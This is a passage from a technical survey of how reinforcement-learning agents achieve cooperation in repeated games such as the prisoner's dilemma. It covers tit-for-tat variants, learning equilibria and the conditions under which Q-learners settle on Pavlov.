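The most recent version, from *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), does not require the agent to know its partner's rewards. To estimate its partner's interests, the agent predicts how the partner will respond to an action, then uses its own value function with the roles swapped to calculate how much it would value the result in the partner's place. Adding this value to its own gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one. The agent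 switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps when its partner's actions have left it too much worse off than it expected to be with a cooperator.

They tested it against learners that use PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two PPO learners earned a joint payoff of 2 per round. A PPO learner and the switching agent together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were learning at once. Without the threat of punishment, the PPO learner exploited the agent, earning 3.7 per round to the agent's 0.7.

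The benefit was less clear in CleanUp-Lite, where two players pick apples that grow only if the players clean a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Two PPO learners scored 14 in total, compared with 16 for a PPO learner and the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner and an agent that always cooperated. The results varied by 2 to 5 points across five runs, so these differences may be due to chance. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. They do not prove a counterpart to the original theorem, and because they fix the length of the punishment in advance, the loss from being punished is not guaranteed to exceed the gain from defecting.

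### When the partner's actions are hidden

All of these agents respond to what their partner does, but often they can't see their partner's actions or can't tell what those actions will lead to. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, propose an agent that responds only to its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold, and otherwise defects.

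The threshold θ lies between two long-run averages. One is what the agent earns when both players cooperate, and the other is what it earns when it cooperates and its partner defects. With a leniency λ between 0 and 1,

θ = (1 − λ) × (average when both cooperate) + λ × (average when only the agent cooperates).

In the prisoner's dilemma these averages are 3 and 0, so a leniency of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

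Average reward is informative only if it eventually depends on how the players behave and not on where they started. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore assume reward ergodicity: for any pair of policies, each player's average reward converges with probability 1 to the same number from every starting state. A game in which one early accident permanently reduces the rewards would violate this assumption.

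The theorem also assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable and that the two defecting policies form an equilibrium that gives both players less than cooperation does. Finally, against a cooperative partner, a player who mixes periods of defection with periods of cooperation must earn at least as much as one who always cooperates. The theorem has two parts.

- If the partner follows a cooperative policy, both players' averages converge to what they earn from mutual cooperation.
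- If the partner behaves in a way that keeps the agent's long-run average below θ, the partner's own long-run average is at most what it earns from mutual defection.

When the partner cooperates, the proof shows that the agent stops defecting after a finite time. Whenever the agent defects against a cooperator, it earns at least as much as from mutual cooperation, which is more than θ. Its total reward therefore rises above the total needed to average θ, by a growing margin. Once the margin is large enough, a run of bad luck is very unlikely to erase it, and the agent cooperates from then on. The other part of the proof bounds the partner's payoff when the agent's average settles below θ. In that case the agent always defects from some point on. The defecting policies form an equilibrium, so the partner can't average more than the payoff from mutual defection.

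### What a partner can get away with

The theorem doesn't cover a partner that keeps the agent's average just above the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma with θ = 2.7, a partner can defect in slightly under 10% of rounds while the agent keeps cooperating. The agent then averages just over 2.7 and the partner almost 3.2, compared with 3 for a partner that always cooperates. In general, the partner can gain up to 2λ per round indefinitely. Always cooperating therefore earns more than always defecting, which yields 1, but it isn't the best reply. Against ordinary tit-for-tat, no partner can average more than R in the long run. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat tolerates small gains but adds them up, so a partner can gain only a fixed amount before being punished.

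Lowering λ narrows the loophole, but makes the agent more likely to punish a cooperative partner after a run of bad luck.

The agent's average also covers the whole game, so it recovers slowly after a long run of defection. Suppose both players have defected for n rounds, leaving the agent with an average of about 1. The partner can restore cooperation by cooperating while the agent still defects, which gives the agent 5 per round and the partner 0. (Peysakhovich and Lerer describe such a partner as "giving flowers to apologize".) At θ = 2.7, this takes about 0.74n rounds, or 74 rounds after 100 rounds of defection, whereas tit-for-tat requires only one.

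A player that counts all rounds equally would still find the apology worthwhile, but a learner that discounts the future might not. At γ = 0.99, restoring cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 150 rounds of mutual defection. A learner that explores at random for the first few hundred rounds could easily pass this point. It would also struggle to learn the agent's rule, because the agent's next move depends on an average that can take more and more values as the game goes on, and a small table of recent actions can't capture the average.

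### Fishery and Pong

For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer replace the fixed threshold with one that changes at every step. The agent simulates many games between two cooperators and takes a low percentile of its total reward up to that step, which allows for bad luck. It then combines this figure with its average total from simulated games against a defector, using λ as before.

They tested this in Fishery, a game where two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the players do best by letting young fish go. With a 10th-percentile cutoff and λ = 0.05, the agent quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting it and kept cooperating with cooperators over games of 1,000 steps.

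They then compared the agent with approximate Markov tit-for-tat in a version of the video game Pong. A player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so the best joint outcome is for nobody to score. In a riskier variant, the other player loses 20 points with probability 1/10 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2 points.

| Game and strategy | Self-play payoff | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
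|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: always cooperative | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pong: always selfish | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| Pong: reward threshold | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong: approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong: always cooperative | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong: always selfish | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Risky Pong: reward threshold | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong: approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

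In ordinary Pong, the threshold agent did slightly better on all three measures, and it needs much less computation because it doesn't simulate the consequences of each of its partner's actions. In the risky version, it could no longer make cooperation more rewarding for its partner than selfish play. The payoffs imply that a selfish player scores roughly 12 to 15 times in a game against a pure cooperator. There is a 20% to 30% chance that none of those points carries the large penalty, and in those games the agent can't detect its partner's behaviour from its own rewards. In many other games, the first penalty comes too late for punishment to outweigh the partner's earlier gains. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat avoids this delay by judging each action by its expected effect.

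The theorem still holds for risky Pong if the game meets its assumptions, since a long enough game would average out the penalties. How long that takes depends on how random the rewards are and how quickly the game settles into its long-run averages. The partners in these tournaments also followed fixed strategies. A learner would face the same delay, since its defections would often go unpunished for long stretches and it would have little evidence that they caused the eventual punishment.

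## Learning algorithms that are in equilibrium with each other

A designer who deploys approximate Markov tit-for-tat gives the other side a reason to cooperate, but might do better by deploying something else. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. Each designer commits to an algorithm without knowing the payoffs, the algorithms play the repeated game, and each designer gets their algorithm's long-run average payoff.

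In a learning equilibrium, neither designer would gain by switching algorithms while the other keeps theirs. This must hold for every payoff table in a given class, because the designers don't know which one their algorithms will face. Earlier theorists mostly studied whether learning rules reach an equilibrium when everyone uses them. Rules can reach one even if a designer would gain by deploying a different rule.

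An efficient learning equilibrium also has to work quickly. Let k be the number of actions, ε a tolerance and δ a small probability of failure. There must be a number of rounds T, growing only polynomially in k, 1/ε and 1/δ, with two properties:

- If both players use the algorithms, then from round T onwards each averages at least what it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, minus ε.
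- If one player switches to another algorithm at any point, then from T rounds later its average is at most ε higher than it would have been, except with probability δ.

Brafman and Tennenholtz include the second condition because a penalty that arrives only after an exponential number of rounds would hardly deter anyone.

### Exploring together and punishing in the dark

The construction starts with a fixed schedule that covers the whole payoff table. One player repeats each action k times before moving to the next, while the other cycles through its k actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this takes four rounds and earns each player a total of 9 points. Both players then know all the payoffs, so they compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, using a shared rule to choose if there are several, and play it from then on.

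In the prisoner's dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection. These two algorithms therefore satisfy every condition above and never cooperate again after the fourth round. To get cooperation, Brafman and Tennenholtz change the target to the pair of actions with the highest total payoff, and call the result a Pareto efficient learning equilibrium. Such a pair can leave one player with less than it could guarantee itself, so the algorithms may include side payments. The prisoner's dilemma needs none. (The payment in the paper's proof is half the joint gain, which can be too small. If one player gains 10 over its guaranteed payoff and the other loses 8, half the joint gain is only 1. Paying half the difference, 9, leaves each player 1 ahead.)

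In both versions, a player who departs from the plan faces punishment forever, as against grim trigger.

Punishing someone who deviates during exploration is harder, because the punisher doesn't yet know which actions hurt the partner. It assumes that every untried pair of actions gives the partner nothing, computes the best punishment on that assumption, and corrects the payoff table whenever a new pair comes up. Suppose the partner defects in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma. The punisher learns that defecting against a cooperator gives the partner 5, so it switches to defection, because it still assumes the partner gets nothing against that. If the partner defects again, the punisher learns that mutual defection gives the partner 1. It keeps defecting, because the partner can get at most 1 against defection but can get 5 against cooperation.

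The general proof uses the same reasoning. In any long enough stretch of play, either the partner averages little more than its minmax payoff or the punisher is likely to discover a new entry, and there are only k² entries. The resulting bound is polynomial but enormous, at about 5 × 10²² rounds for two actions, payoffs of up to 5 and a tolerance of 0.1.

The punisher also has to see the partner's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz use a pair of games to show that no general construction works without this information.

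| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The row player's payoffs are the same in both games. The only equilibrium of game 1 is bottom right, and the only one of game 2 is top left. If the row player can't see the column player's payoffs, it can't tell the games apart. In game 2, the column player can then behave as its algorithm would in game 1, which leads the row player to choose bottom and earns the column player 10 instead of 9. Games in which both players always get the same payoff are an exception. Each player can try actions at random for long enough and then repeat the one that gave its best result, even if it sees only its own actions and payoffs.

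### The folk theorem as an algorithm

Once the players know the game, they still have to compute a target and a punishment. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, showed that for two players with a payoff table, this takes only polynomial time if they care about average payoffs. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find each player's minmax payoff, and the strategy that holds the player to it, by solving a game in which one side maximises that payoff and the other minimises it. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoff is 1 and the punishment is to defect.
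2. Choose a feasible target that gives both players more than this. One choice is the egalitarian point, which makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their minmax payoffs as large as possible. Here it is mutual cooperation, where each gains 2. In other games, the players may have to alternate between outcomes to reach it.
3. Count how many rounds of punishment cancel the gain from deviating. A deviation gains 5 − 3 = 2, and each round of punishment costs 3 − 1 = 2, so the count is 1.

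With one round of punishment, the deviator only breaks even. With two rounds, the deviator gets 7 and a cooperator gets 9. Rounding the ratio up gives a strict deterrent only when the ratio isn't a whole number. The count also ignores discounting, so it can be too low for players who give later rounds less weight.

A Markov game makes the second step harder, because there are far too many policies to list in a table. Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, consider games that restart repeatedly, with players who care about their average payoff per game. Their algorithm avoids the table by finding the policy that a single controller of both players would use to maximise a weighted sum of the two payoffs. This problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

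The algorithm first gives all the weight to one player, then all of it to the other. This produces two extreme outcomes, which usually lie on opposite sides of the line where both players gain equally. It then picks the weights that make the two outcomes equally good and solves the problem again. The new outcome replaces whichever one lies on its side of the line. Each step at least halves the area in which a better outcome could still lie. If the area starts at 10,000 and the tolerance is 0.1, 21 steps are enough.

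Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the algorithm on small grid games. In one modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, each player can race for a shared goal in the centre or walk to a private goal further away. When both raced for the centre, each averaged 46.5. The researchers expected the algorithm to send both players to their private goals, with a race for the centre as the threat. The algorithm found a slightly better arrangement, in which one player walks towards the shared goal and waits beside it until the other reaches its private goal. The players swap roles from game to game, and each averages 88.8.

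These algorithms need a full description of the game, from which they compute how to cooperate without any learning. Brafman and Tennenholtz add an exploration phase so that the players can learn the game. They also extend their cooperative version to Markov games, if the players observe everything and know roughly how long the best joint policy takes to reach its long-run average.

### Three or more players

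With three players, even approximating a minmax payoff closely is NP-hard, as Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*. They start from a problem known to be hard, colouring a network's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes match, and turn it into a game in which two players punish a third. The punishers each name a node and a colour, and the third player tries to guess one of the nodes. The third player scores 1 for a correct guess, and also whenever the punishers' answers contradict a valid colouring. With n nodes, the punishers can hold the third player to an average of 1/n if the network has a valid colouring. If it has none, the third player can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Anyone who could compute the minmax payoff accurately enough could therefore tell whether a valid colouring exists.

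Borgs and colleagues also rule out a general method for finding equilibria that don't need this punishment. They take any one-shot game and add a "kibitzer", who picks one player and suggests a different action. If the suggestion would have earned that player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. Payoffs always sum to zero and everyone can guarantee at least zero on average, so in equilibrium everyone gets exactly zero. That is possible only if the kibitzer never has a profitable suggestion, which means the original players are in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round.

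Solving a three-player repeated game can therefore be as hard as solving a two-player one-shot game. The two-player problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. If they are right, no fast learning algorithm can be a best reply to copies of itself in every game with three or more players.

In the two-player case, Brafman and Tennenholtz call their construction efficient because it takes few rounds, but the original version requires computing a one-shot equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete. The cooperative version requires only the highest total payoff in the table and the two minmax payoffs, which are easy to compute.

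Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, reply that if computing time matters, it should limit the deviators too. They let players remember the results of earlier computations, and consider only deviations that a player could compute in polynomial time. If secure public-key encryption exists, an approximate equilibrium is then easy to find for any fixed number of players. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions. If someone deviates, the others use their moves in the game to exchange an encrypted random number, which the deviator can see but can't decode. The others use this number to coordinate a random-looking punishment that the deviator can't predict. Coordination also removes the computational obstacle, since finding the best joint punishment is a standard linear programming problem.

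In this version the players punish forever, even when this lowers their own payoffs. Halpern and colleagues also construct a subgame-perfect version in which punishments are shorter and the encryption key changes regularly.

Both results concern general methods that must work for every game. In a three-player dilemma where each player's defection hurts the other two, the players don't have to search for a punishment. Andersen and Conitzer give an algorithm that usually finds an equilibrium in games with more than two players and randomly drawn payoffs.

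### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Jacq and colleagues combine the folk-theorem calculation with Q-learning. Each agent learns three kinds of value from the same experience.

| Estimate | What it measures | Value in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Everyone's total payoff if all players maximise it | 6 in total, so Vc = 3 each |
| Defecting, one per player | The most a player can get while the others cooperate | Vd = 5 |
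| Retaliation, one per player | The most a player can get while the others try to minimise it | Vr = 1 |

With N players this makes 2N + 1 sets of estimates, or five for two players. The agents use these estimates in place of known payoffs when they count the games of punishment:

K = ⌈(Vd − Vc)/(Vc − Vr)⌉.

If cooperation is worth no more than retaliation, as in rock-paper-scissors, K is infinite.

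The algorithm is provably a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, in which swapping the players' strategies also swaps their payoffs. When everyone uses it, the players jointly explore every action in every state again and again, so their estimates converge as in ordinary Q-learning. After some finite time, they play the folk-theorem strategy whenever they are not exploring. If one player uses another algorithm but still explores everything, the others learn the right values and retaliate correctly. If that player avoids part of the game, the others learn to cooperate and retaliate within the part it visits. The best cooperative payoff there is no higher than in the whole game, so the player gains nothing by restricting play.

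Exploration must also become rare enough, since a selfish player can exploit partners who are acting at random. The proof gives a formula for how much exploration is safe. In the prisoner's dilemma with K = 1, defecting already does as well as cooperating, so no amount is safe. With K = 2, exploration is safe in up to 47% of rounds. This helps explain why Jacq and colleagues found that one extra game of retaliation made the algorithm much more robust.

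In the experiments, averaged over 20 runs of each game, selfish Q-learners and policy-gradient learners never scored higher against the algorithm than a copy of it did. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma where a player gets 10 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited, two copies do best by taking turns exploiting each other, for an average of 3.5 each.

Another experiment used a three-player game about sharing a cake. Each player gets 1/3 if they all share, while a player who robs the others gets 1/2. The others can punish a robber by poisoning the cake. A robber gains 1/6 but loses 1/3 in one round of punishment, so even K = 1 is a strict deterrent. A Q-learner facing two copies of the algorithm learned to share.

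The guarantee depends on a lot of coordination. Agents must observe everyone's rewards, agree when to explore, and know when the game restarts. With three or more players, they must also organise joint retaliation, and the theorem covers only one deviator at a time. Symmetry also matters. Jacq and colleagues cite a class of asymmetric games in which players compete for congested resources and no learning equilibrium exists.

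### Testing whether the partner is learning to cooperate

When agents explore on their own schedules, they can't treat every unexpected action as a defection. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché replace the shared exploration schedule with a statistical test. Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise the players' total reward and another to minimise the partner's reward.

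To decide when to punish, the agent fits two models to the partner's recent actions. In the first, the partner is learning to maximise the total reward while exploring at some unknown rate. The second is a flexible neural network that can fit almost any behaviour. At the end of each 20-step episode, the agent resamples its records many times and calculates how much better the first model predicts the partner's actions than the second. If the q-th quantile of these differences is below zero, the agent punishes for one episode. A higher q makes it less quick to punish. The agent also announces its punishments so that another learning tit-for-tat agent won't mistake them for defection.

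Agents have an incentive to cheat on a test like this. Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that simulates the test and acts selfishly whenever it expects to pass. They ran a prisoner's dilemma for 4,000 steps, with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited. The exploiter in the table assumes a q of 0.95, whatever value its partner uses. The table lists the agent's average payoff first.

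| Agent's q | Against a copy | Against the exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The most suspicious agent punishes the exploiter heavily but seems to lose a little against its own copy, probably through false alarms. The most lenient agent does better against its own copy but loses more to the exploiter. Standard errors are as large as 0.1, so the exploiter's advantage over a loyal partner at q = 0.95 (−0.98 against −1.11) could be noise. When Clifton and Riché treated the full set of results as a game between designers, in equilibrium one designer chose an exploiter 12% of the time. The exploitation was temporary, and by the last ten episodes every pairing averaged within 0.03 of full cooperation.

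These results are experimental and cover only particular opponents. The exploiter plans only one step ahead, and a more far-sighted one might do better. In another version of the paper, Clifton and Riché prove that when agents can verify whether their partner is following a cooperative algorithm, the construction is a learning equilibrium that maximises the chosen measure of total welfare. They have no such proof for agents that must infer the partner's algorithm from its actions.

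### Agreeing on an algorithm and on what is fair

The main objection to all these constructions is that the designers have to choose matching algorithms. In a learning equilibrium, neither designer gains by switching algorithms if the other keeps theirs, but this doesn't give them a way to coordinate on those algorithms in the first place.

Even a small mismatch between the players' algorithms can permanently prevent cooperation. Suppose two designers both pick Brafman and Tennenholtz's cooperative algorithm, but each assigns the first role to their own player. Each player cooperates in the first two rounds and expects the other to defect in the second. Both see a deviation, start punishing, and earn 1 per round from then on. Ordinary tit-for-tat can cooperate with any partner that cooperates, without an agreement about roles.

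Designers can also disagree about which outcome their agents should aim for, and the agents may then punish each other for trying to cooperate, as Stastny and colleagues found. In one of Munoz de Cote and Littman's grid games, one possible outcome gives the two players 32.1 and 42.1, and another gives them 85 and −10. An agent that maximises the sum prefers the second, because its total is slightly higher. The egalitarian solution mixes the two, using the second only about a tenth of the time, which gives each player 37.2.

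Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could recommend the algorithms and any side payments. The mediator would not need to enforce them, since neither side gains by ignoring the advice if the other follows it. Clifton and Riché propose that the designers agree on a measure of welfare before deploying their agents. This is realistic when a few identifiable companies or governments build the systems and can talk to each other, but much less so when strangers' programs meet in an open market.

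Jacq and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, the turn-taking their agents use also maximises the payoff of the worst-off player. Designers who favour the highest total payoff and designers who favour equality can therefore agree on it.

When designers try to agree on a measure of welfare in an asymmetric game, each may gain by misrepresenting their agent's rewards. Clifton and Riché assume that agents know each other's rewards, and describe this as perhaps their most restrictive assumption. They suggest borrowing methods from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by reporting their preferences truthfully.

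## Two Q-learners that remember one round

The algorithms in the previous section cooperate by design. An ordinary Q-learner has no built-in concept of cooperation or punishment. If it remembers one round, it has to learn any conditional strategy by updating the eight estimates in its table while its partner's estimates are also changing.

### Which strategies can last

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Yuki Usui and Masahiko Ueda consider two players who take turns learning. Each player learns the best reply to the other's current strategy, then keeps that reply fixed while the other learns. A strategy is a resting point of this process if it is the best reply to itself after every possible outcome of the previous round.

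Usui and Ueda checked all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. For each one, they assumed that both players use it, calculated the eight resulting Q-values, and tested whether a learner with those values would choose the strategy's actions. Three strategies pass this test for a range of discount factors.

| Strategy | Condition | At T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | none | every γ |
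| Grim trigger | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) | γ above 1/2 |
| Pavlov | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) | no γ below 1 |

Most of the others fail for simple reasons. For example, always cooperating is not a best reply to itself, because a player who defects gets T instead of R while the partner keeps cooperating.

The same three strategies matter when both players learn at once. Janusz Meylahn and Maximilian Schäfer point out in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* that if both players' Q-tables hold the values for one of these equilibria, the updates average to zero.

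### Why tit-for-tat is not among them

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat. Each will next copy the other's last action, so nothing else about the previous round affects what a player can earn from then on. A player who has just cooperated can therefore earn the same amount whether the partner cooperated or defected, because the partner will cooperate next either way. But tit-for-tat requires the player to cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

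The table compares each action that tit-for-tat prescribes with the alternative, assuming that both players follow tit-for-tat afterwards.

| Previous round | Prescribed action and its value | Value of the other action | Prescribed action is best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate, R/(1 − γ) | (T + γS)/(1 − γ²) | γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 |
| Only the partner defected | defect, (T + γS)/(1 − γ²) | R/(1 − γ) | γ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 |
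| Only the player defected | cooperate, (S + γT)/(1 − γ²) | P/(1 − γ) | γ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4 |
| Both defected | defect, P/(1 − γ) | (S + γT)/(1 − γ²) | γ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4 |

Cooperating on the normal path requires a γ of at least 2/3, because a less patient player would not cooperate. Retaliating after a single defection requires a γ of at most 2/3, because a more patient player would rather forgive. Both conditions hold only at γ = 2/3, and the conditions in the last two rows both hold only at γ = 1/4, so no γ satisfies all four.

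The two critical values coincide only when T + S = R + P. For example, both equal 1/4 when T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Even then, both actions are equally good in every state, so the smallest error in a learner's estimates can lead it away from tit-for-tat.

This also fully explains why tit-for-tat is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When both players use memory-one strategies, a history affects the future only through its last round, so a strategy is a best reply after every history exactly when it is a best reply after every possible last round. A player can still learn to cooperate with a partner who is committed to tit-for-tat, but neither player will learn tit-for-tat as a reply to tit-for-tat.

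### Pavlov's condition

Two Pavlov players who have just cooperated will go on cooperating, which is worth R/(1 − γ) to each. If one of them defects, it gets T. The players' actions then differ, so both defect in the next round and get P, after which they resume cooperating. Defecting is therefore worth T + γP + γ²R/(1 − γ), and cooperating is better when

R + γR > T + γP, or γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

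After mutual defection the comparison is the same, because both players again cooperate under Pavlov. After a mismatch, both defect. A player who cooperated instead would get S rather than P and delay the return to cooperation by one round, so defecting is always better there.

A suitable γ exists only if T + P < 2R. With the payoffs used here, both sides equal 6, so Pavlov is never a resting point.

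Even where Pavlov works, cooperating can be worth only slightly more than defecting. Usui and Ueda simulated a learner against a fixed Pavlov player with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.9. The learner adopted Pavlov, as predicted, but after mutual cooperation the theoretical value is 40 for cooperating and 39.3 for defecting. A difference this small matters once both players' estimates fluctuate.

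### Remembering two rounds

There are 65,536 deterministic strategies with a two-round memory, too many to check by hand. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Ueda, 2021) narrows them down with a version of the argument that rules out tit-for-tat. If the partner's strategy ignores a detail of the earlier round, the best reply ignores it too. A strategy that is its own best reply must therefore respond to the same details as its partner does, which leaves 2,048 candidates.

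Ueda proves that three of these are resting points under suitable conditions. Delayed grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated two rounds ago. Odd-numbered and even-numbered rounds then form two separate games, each with a discount factor of γ², so γ² must exceed the usual grim-trigger threshold. At the payoffs used here, γ must be above 0.71. The same reasoning applies to delayed Pavlov, which, like Pavlov, is never a resting point at these payoffs.

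The third strategy, All-or-None, cooperates if the players' actions matched in each of the last two rounds. It responds to a defection with two rounds of mutual defection, then returns to cooperation. The extra round of punishment deters defection when γ is above about 0.62, so learners with a two-round memory have a forgiving equilibrium at payoffs where Pavlov fails.

Longer memory does not remove existing equilibria. Ueda shows that a player never needs to remember more than n rounds to reply optimally to a partner who remembers n rounds. Always defecting therefore remains an equilibrium, however much the learners remember.

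### From always defecting to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two learners that begin by always defecting end up at Pavlov, even though always defecting is a resting point where they could have stayed forever. The payoffs depend on a number g between 1 and 2, with R = 2g, T = 2 + g, P = 2 and S = g. In the main example g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, so T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. This is a mild dilemma, because defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.2 and Pavlov is an equilibrium for any γ above 0.125.

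In the simplest version of the theorem, the learner plays a copy of itself and never explores. The game begins as if both players had just defected, and defecting has the higher estimate in every state. Write Q(DD, C) for the initial estimate of cooperating after mutual defection, and similarly for the others. The learner reaches Pavlov if

P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < R/(1 − γ) − (R − P)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

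and Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C). In the example, the chain of inequalities becomes

5 < Q(DD, C) < 6.5 < Q(CC, C) < 9.

Permanent mutual defection is worth 5, alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation (starting with defection) is worth 6.5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9.

As an example of the theorem, suppose Q(DD, D) = 7, Q(DD, C) = 6, Q(CC, D) = 9 and Q(CC, C) = 8, with a step size of 0.1.

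| Rounds | What both players do | What the learner's estimates do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | defect | Q(DD, D) falls from 7 to just below 6 |
| 18 to 25 | alternate, cooperating first | Q(CC, D) falls from 9 to 7.97 |
| 26 onwards | cooperate | Q(CC, C) rises from 8 towards 9 |

At first, repeated mutual defection pulls Q(DD, D) down towards its true value of 5. Once it drops below Q(DD, C), the learner cooperates after mutual defection but still defects after mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues call this intermediate strategy lose-shift. Play then alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which pulls Q(CC, D) down towards 6.5. When that estimate falls below Q(CC, C), the learner also cooperates after mutual cooperation, so it is now playing Pavlov. Each stage takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α, where α is the step size.

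Learning can get stuck if the initial estimates are below their limits. If Q(DD, C) started below 5, defecting would always look better after mutual defection, so the learner would never try cooperating. If Q(CC, C) started below 6.5, the learner would never leave lose-shift and would average 2.8 per round instead of 3.6.

A programmer can easily choose the initial estimates in a table, but not in a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest first training the learner with completely random play. In the example, this produces estimates of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. These values violate the theorem's conditions, which require Q(DD, C) to be below 6.5. With a step size of 0.1, the updates still lead to permanent cooperation after nine rounds of defection and alternation, which shows that the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

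### Adding exploration

The second theorem allows the learner to explore with a small probability ε in each round. If ε and the step size α are small enough, the learner reaches "Pavlov or lose-shift" within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The conclusion is weaker than before, because two lose-shift players cooperate in only half of all rounds. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the learner stays with either strategy.

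The proof treats exploration as a disturbance to the path the learners would follow without it. It bounds the probability of more than a few exploratory actions, then bounds how far a few such actions can move each estimate. If the total movement is smaller than the gaps between the estimates, the strategies change in the same order as they would without exploration.

These bounds are very loose. For the first 17 rounds of the worked example, the bound guarantees a 90% chance of staying on the path only if ε is below about 0.0000004. Even at ε = 0.01, the actual chance that neither player explores in those 17 rounds is about 71%.

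Simulations show cooperation at much higher exploration rates. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 games of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε, with optimistic initial estimates. Cooperation was likely when both were small and disappeared at ε = 0.2. They attribute this to Pavlov no longer being a resting point, but by their formula it remains one until ε reaches about 0.26. A likelier cause is random movement in the estimates, which can reverse a small margin.

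They also trained a neural network against a random player and then against itself, with γ = 0.8 and the exploration rate falling from 1/2 to 1/100. It began by always defecting and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps.

### Why both players share a table

In all these results, both players use the same table or network to choose their actions, and the proofs depend on this. Without exploration, players who share a table and start from mutual defection always act alike, so the learner only compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. It never gets 3.8 for exploiting its partner or 1.8 for being exploited, so during learning it never faces the temptation to exploit that defines the prisoner's dilemma.

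The learner doesn't experience punishment either. Pavlov defects after a mismatch, but the initial strategy already did, and without exploration no update changes the entries for mismatches. The final strategy is an equilibrium that would punish a deviation, but the learner didn't discover the value of punishing.

Two separate tables with identical initial estimates would produce the same play, as long as neither player explored. If the tables differed slightly, one player would start cooperating before the other and get 1.8 instead of 3.6. Play would then enter the mismatched states, and a proof would have to track sixteen estimates that influence one another.

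Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations from *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn (2023), in which learners with separate tables still cooperate most of the time. Those learners keep switching strategies but mostly play Pavlov. Randomness in learning can disrupt cooperation, but it can also help by moving learners out of mutual defection.

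Fluctuations can affect tit-for-tat in a similar way. Meylahn and Schäfer describe work by Tobias Galla (2011) in which learners choose among three fixed strategies (tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect) and follow each choice for a set period. Random fluctuations can then produce recurring cycles of cooperation and defection.

### Independent learners that never stop exploring

In a July 2026 paper, Meylahn and Schäfer analyse two learners with separate Q-tables, a constant step size and a constant exploration rate. They argue that pricing programs need to keep exploring in practice because demand and competitors change. Each player has sixteen possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs of strategies, called strategy profiles. The learners never settle permanently on one profile, so the relevant measure of cooperation is the share of time they spend in each.

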